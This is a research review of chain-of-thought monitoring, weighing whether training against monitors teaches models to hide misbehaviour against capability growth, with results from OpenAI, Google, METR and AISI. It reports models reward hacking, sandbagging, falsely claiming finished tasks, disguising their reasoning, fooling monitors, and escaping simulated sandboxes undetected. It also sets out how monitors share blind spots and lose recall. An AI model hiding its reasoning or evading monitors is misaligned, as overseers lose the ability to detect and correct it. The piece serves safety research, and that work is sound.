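Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs and not on what any method of inspecting how it reached them finds, because such training teaches the model to defeat the inspection. John Wentworth goes further and objects even to training on judgements of outputs, since that also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls chain-of-thought monitoring one layer of defence among several and recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

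Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that a general ban on using a model's internal activity in training goes too far. In Nanda's view, all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and whether it is safe to include internal activity is an empirical question. Internal activity might reveal things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also doubts that interpretability tools are good enough yet to serve as a final test, and does not trust any existing lie detector. If those doubts are right, reserving the tools for evaluation protects less than supporters of the ban assume.

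Bronson Schoen replied that developers must have some detector left over. Developers who train against bad behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and after that its internal activity. If they train against the internal activity and the bad signs disappear, they have nowhere further to look. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. One of Schoen's examples is OpenAI, which had to produce a whole paper to argue that training against a model's reasoning leads to concealment.

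*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training against some monitors, perhaps many, if they are strong and different enough from one another. Ideally, the easiest way to evade one monitor would trigger another in the training set and several held-out ones. The post relies partly on Anthropic's backdoor experiment, in which two monitors together were much harder to evade than either alone. It also cites *The Obfuscation Atlas*, from the research organisation FAR, in which coding models trained against deception probes learned either to shift their activations or to justify their cheating in the output. The models stayed honest when the penalties for detection and for drifting from the starting model were large enough.

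The post also suggests gentler uses of a monitor's verdict than a penalty. A language model could describe the misbehaviour it found, turn that into a general principle, and help train the model on it. Another option is to drop flagged attempts from training. This resembles MacDermott's filter but acts within the run, so it still puts some pressure on the model. Unflagged cheats are still rewarded, so training continues to favour the cheats that the monitor misses.

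In the comments, the post's author accepted that held-out monitors are valuable but doubted that they are essential, noting that parents rarely leave a child untaught in some situations just to check whether other lessons have generalised. A commenter replied that developers need a held-out measure to know whether training on many monitors produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The commenter has the better argument. Training on a varied set of monitors may make honesty more likely, but those monitors cannot confirm it, because a model that hid its misbehaviour would pass them all too.

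### Monitors that fail together

Holding a monitor out of the reward does not help much if it makes the same mistakes as the monitors used in training. Suppose monitor A is used in training, monitor B is held out, and each catches 80 of a model's 100 typical cheats. If their mistakes are independent, B catches 16 of the 20 cheats that A misses. If 15 of those 20 also get past B, it catches only five. Training against A shifts the model toward the cheats that A misses, so in the second case B's recall could fall from 80% to 25%, even though B never affected the reward.

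To measure this overlap, developers would need to train a model against A, confirm independently which of its remaining attempts are cheats, and count how many of those B catches. Each monitor's overall recall is not enough. Two language-model judges with different instructions might share many blind spots. A judge that reads code and a probe that reads activations may share fewer, but this is uncertain because training can change several things at once. In the experiments on conditional and parametric spillover, for example, penalizing outputs also removed evidence from reasoning that no grader had read.

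*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* offers more encouraging evidence. The fresh probes that still worked after training were linear, even when the training had used a non-linear detector. They therefore did not share that detector's failures, at least on examples like those the researchers fitted them to.

Developers also have to make sure a monitor they meant to keep out of training stays out. Anthropic could no longer be sure of this for chain-of-thought monitors after the accidental exposures that Redwood Research documented.

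## Monitors that weaken without any pressure to evade them

A monitor held out of training puts no pressure on models to evade it, but it can still catch less deception with each new model. Korbak and colleagues argued for reading chains of thought partly on the grounds that hard tasks force models to write down intermediate results. A more capable model can work out more of these results in its activations and so write down less of what a monitor needs, even if no flag has ever lowered its reward.

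If this is why detection falls behind, the conclusion of the argument from selection is true but its explanation is wrong. The remedy is also different, because keeping a monitor out of training protects it from selection but doesn't help if the chain of thought contains less and less information.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Selection should do most damage to the monitor whose verdicts enter the reward. Capability growth should also weaken monitors that training never used. Checking a held-out monitor is not enough to separate them, because a model that learns to hide from one monitor may become harder for others to read. A cleaner test would train the same starting model twice, with and without the penalty, and measure two monitors after each run. With invented figures, it might look like this:

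| | Recall of monitor A | Recall of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 80% |
| After training with no penalty | 70% | 70% |
| After training with a penalty from A | 30% | 60% |

Ordinary training reduces the recall of both monitors by 10 points. The penalty reduces A's recall by another 40 points and, because the two monitors share some blind spots, B's by another 10. Without the unpenalised run to compare against, a developer might attribute all 50 points lost on A to selection, or all 20 lost on B to capability growth.

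Recall can also mislead if a penalty removes only the cheats that are easiest to catch. Suppose that in every 1,000 attempts a model cheats obviously 50 times and subtly 50 times, and the monitor catches only the obvious cheats. If training eliminates those, recall falls from 50% to zero, but the number of undetected cheats stays at 50. Reporting that number alongside recall avoids this mistake.

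Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains something close to a paired comparison. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

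This supports selection as the explanation, although the evidence is one pair of small runs. The comparison would also be harder to interpret if hacking increased in the second run, since a constant number of mentions would then mean fewer mentions per hack.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al.) introduced 13 evaluations across 24 test environments to track how readable OpenAI's models were. The evaluations used three kinds of test, and the monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking.

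Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and measure whether the monitor detects its influence. For example, the prompt for a multiple-choice question might include a hint that the answer is D. But the model would sometimes have chosen D anyway. Suppose it chooses D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor is scored as having perfect recall if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of those answers.

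Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor checks whether the reasoning behind each correct answer uses one of them. One problem asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. A model can find the speed using the Lorentz factor from special relativity.

Outcome-property tests use situations where the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have cheated. The monitor then has to find evidence of the cheating in the model's reasoning or actions.

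The score for most tests is

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that guesses at random has a g-mean² of 0.25, and one with 90% recall and 10% false alarms scores 0.81. Process tests count only recall, because a wrong answer can still come from a valid method. G-mean² does not depend on how common the behaviour is, which matters when comparing models that cheat at different rates. F1, a more familiar score, does depend on this because it combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A monitor with 99% recall and 1% false alarms has an F1 of 0.99 if half of all attempts are cheats, but only 0.66 if one in a hundred is. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

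Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement-learning runs at OpenAI, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. OpenAI did not apply direct pressure to the style or content of reasoning in its main training runs, so the results mostly show what happens without selection by a reasoning monitor. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed fairly steady, except for a considerable fall midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the length of the reasoning, and more thinking time generally made models easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only actions and answers.

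Three of the simpler intervention tests got worse during the o3 run. Shorter reasoning probably explains two of them. The third tested sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and its score became unreliable when the model almost stopped sandbagging. Guan, Wang and colleagues later released a new way to filter out noise-dominated cases in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

To study pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of computing power, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slight loss of ability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". Larger models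 do more computation for each word they write, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

Some behaviour was hard to detect even in these models. In one environment every tool failed, and the model could either admit this or falsely claim to have finished the task. The monitor missed some of these lies, probably because the model didn't need to plan them. A monitor can therefore have low recall without selection pressure or a recent gain in the model's capability.

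Guan and colleagues also deliberately rewarded two models, about the size of o4-mini, for being harder to monitor. One received more reward when its reasoning revealed little about its later actions. Its monitorability fell sharply overall, mostly because its reasoning became much shorter, but it continued to fall after the length had stabilised. The other model lost reward for discussing any of three topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations got worse, and only slightly. Selection should produce a narrow loss like this, and the small size of the loss fits the rare-enemy principle, since Guan and colleagues suspect that the topics seldom came up in training.

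Training a model against one evaluator can also weaken another. While monitoring large training runs, OpenAI found a few cases where text in a model's final response fooled the monitors, although the model had apparently written it to fool a reward model. A monitor that never affected the reward can therefore become less accurate for reasons other than growth in the model's capabilities.

### Control over the written reasoning

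A model that can control what goes into its chain of thought is able to hide reasoning from monitors, whether or not it does. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, measured this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. OpenAI combined such instructions with questions from five existing benchmarks to make more than 13,000 tasks, and tested 13 models on them.

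The best of the leading models complied in 15.4% of cases and the worst in 0.1%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept doing so. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. The test's main weakness is that following a user's instruction about style is only a stand-in for hiding something on the model's own initiative.

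Fine-tuning can increase these models' low control. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that it raised scores on OpenAI's test by 5.9% on average. The gain was still 5.0% without an instruction similar to one in ReasonIF, another test of the same ability.

Later models have much more control. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 post by Mowshowitz, quotes results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the share of attempts in which each model succeeded was:

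| Model | Successful control of reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Capability cannot explain all the differences between models. In October, Cheng noted that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control than any newer model, and that even weaker Gemini models generally had more than OpenAI's models. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because OpenAI's test did not yet exist. How each company trains its models must also matter. Pressure on the reasoning is one possible cause, but companies also train models on different data and to follow different kinds of instructions.

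Differences in training data might also explain why Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control, while the March study found that control fell more than tenfold in a small open model as it trained on mathematics. Such narrow training may weaken a model's ability to follow unrelated instructions, whereas the varied training of a commercial model may strengthen it, but this is a guess.

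### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Wang and colleagues connect the ability to solve problems without written reasoning to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model's perplexity falls as it gets better at predicting the next token. If it always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, and at 1/4 it would be 4. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture also increase this ability. They call both this ability and a model's control over its reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that the two together suggest models become harder to monitor as they improve.

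draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on LessWrong, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so a correlation cannot show which change made the difference. For the question of selection this hardly matters. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and no monitor's verdict enters that objective.

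Researchers often express a model's ability to reason without writing as a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for problems the model solves 50% of the time without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes some of the human solving times from existing data and small trials, and estimates the rest with a language model. It also measures a problem's difficulty by the fewest tokens of written reasoning o3-mini needs to solve it.

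The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, found a large jump in this ability. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

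According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model had reached problems that would take the student about six minutes. When AISI ran an earlier version of this test in September, it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

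AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, so it does not show how often models omit content from their reasoning in normal use.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT and less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its episodes across the whole test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes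 there. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Capability growth explains these results better than selection against a particular monitor does, because the monitor in the sandbox test belonged to AISI and there is no evidence that developers trained against it. But developers may penalise similar behaviour with their own graders, so some indirect selection is possible.

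### When the monitor improves too

Progress in AI also produces better monitors. In Guan and colleagues' tests, larger monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that reasoned for longer, especially when they could read the chain of thought. Asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped.

METR (2026) tested pairs of models, with one attempting a hidden side task and the other monitoring it. More capable models were better in both roles. When the monitor could not see the other model's reasoning, the ratio of the two models' time horizons seemed to predict how often the side task went unnoticed. These time horizons are for ordinary tasks, on which models can reason in writing.

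A developer could therefore fall behind without any selection. Suppose an agent and its monitor can both handle tasks that take a person eight hours. If a new agent can handle 16-hour tasks and the monitor stays the same, the ratio of the agent's task length to the monitor's rises from 1 to 2. Replacing the monitor with an equally capable model brings it back to 1. In this case, how quickly the monitor falls behind depends on how often developers release new models, not on the number of gradient steps in between. Developers could use the newest model as the monitor, but they may trust an older and weaker one more.

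When monitors could see GPT-5's reasoning, the share of its side tasks they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often from its actions. If models start writing down less of their reasoning, developers will lose some of this benefit, even if the monitors are as capable as the models they watch.

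### Learning about monitors from documents

Models can also become harder to monitor when they are trained on text about monitoring. The model that Anwar and colleagues tested on the customer-support task had learned to disguise its reasoning from such text, but further training then reversed much of the change.

Neither selection nor capability growth explains the result, because the model had no penalised attempts to learn from and did not need to become more capable. If this happens in ordinary pretraining, a model might conceal things from a monitor it has never encountered, including one its developers have only written about.

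Mowshowitz suggests that something similar may have affected GPT-6 Astra, because pretraining data may now include many accounts of AI laboratories reading models' reasoning. OpenAI does not consider this in its explanation of Astra's lower monitorability. The experiment shows that documents can have this effect when developers train a model on them directly, but a few such texts among trillions of words might do much less. Developers could test this by pretraining two models that are identical except that one's data excludes text about monitoring.

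### How much selection explains

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, and says that neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor changes in architecture were the main cause. Astra does use recurrent depth, a technique that processes the same text more than once before producing an answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

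Mowshowitz accepts that capability accounts for much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed. The decline was larger than earlier trends suggested, and few if any people predicted it. It was also concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. This pattern would be expected if training had taught Astra to avoid incriminating itself, but it doesn't prove that training did so. A model could also infer which thoughts would get it into trouble, and some of these tests may need less written reasoning than others.

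Selection could plausibly act on reasoning indirectly. One route, described in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. This resembles the spillover from penalties on outputs. Another route is accidental exposure of reasoning to graders, although OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from its own incidents.

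Selection clearly explains some of the losses in experiments where a penalty reached the reasoning, including OpenAI's coding runs and Google's small training run. It probably explains only a minor part of the decline in commercial models during 2026. The growth in unwritten reasoning follows improvements in pretraining, where no monitor is involved, and AISI's action monitor caught less even though it had no known role in training. Selection may explain more of the change in control over reasoning, because that control differs between companies, but nobody has separated the effect of selection from that of other features of their training.

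This judgement depends partly on developers' own accounts of what they rewarded. A company could test it by training a current model with and without each suspected source of pressure, then checking both versions with the same held-out monitors. Google's comparison shows this is feasible on a small scale.
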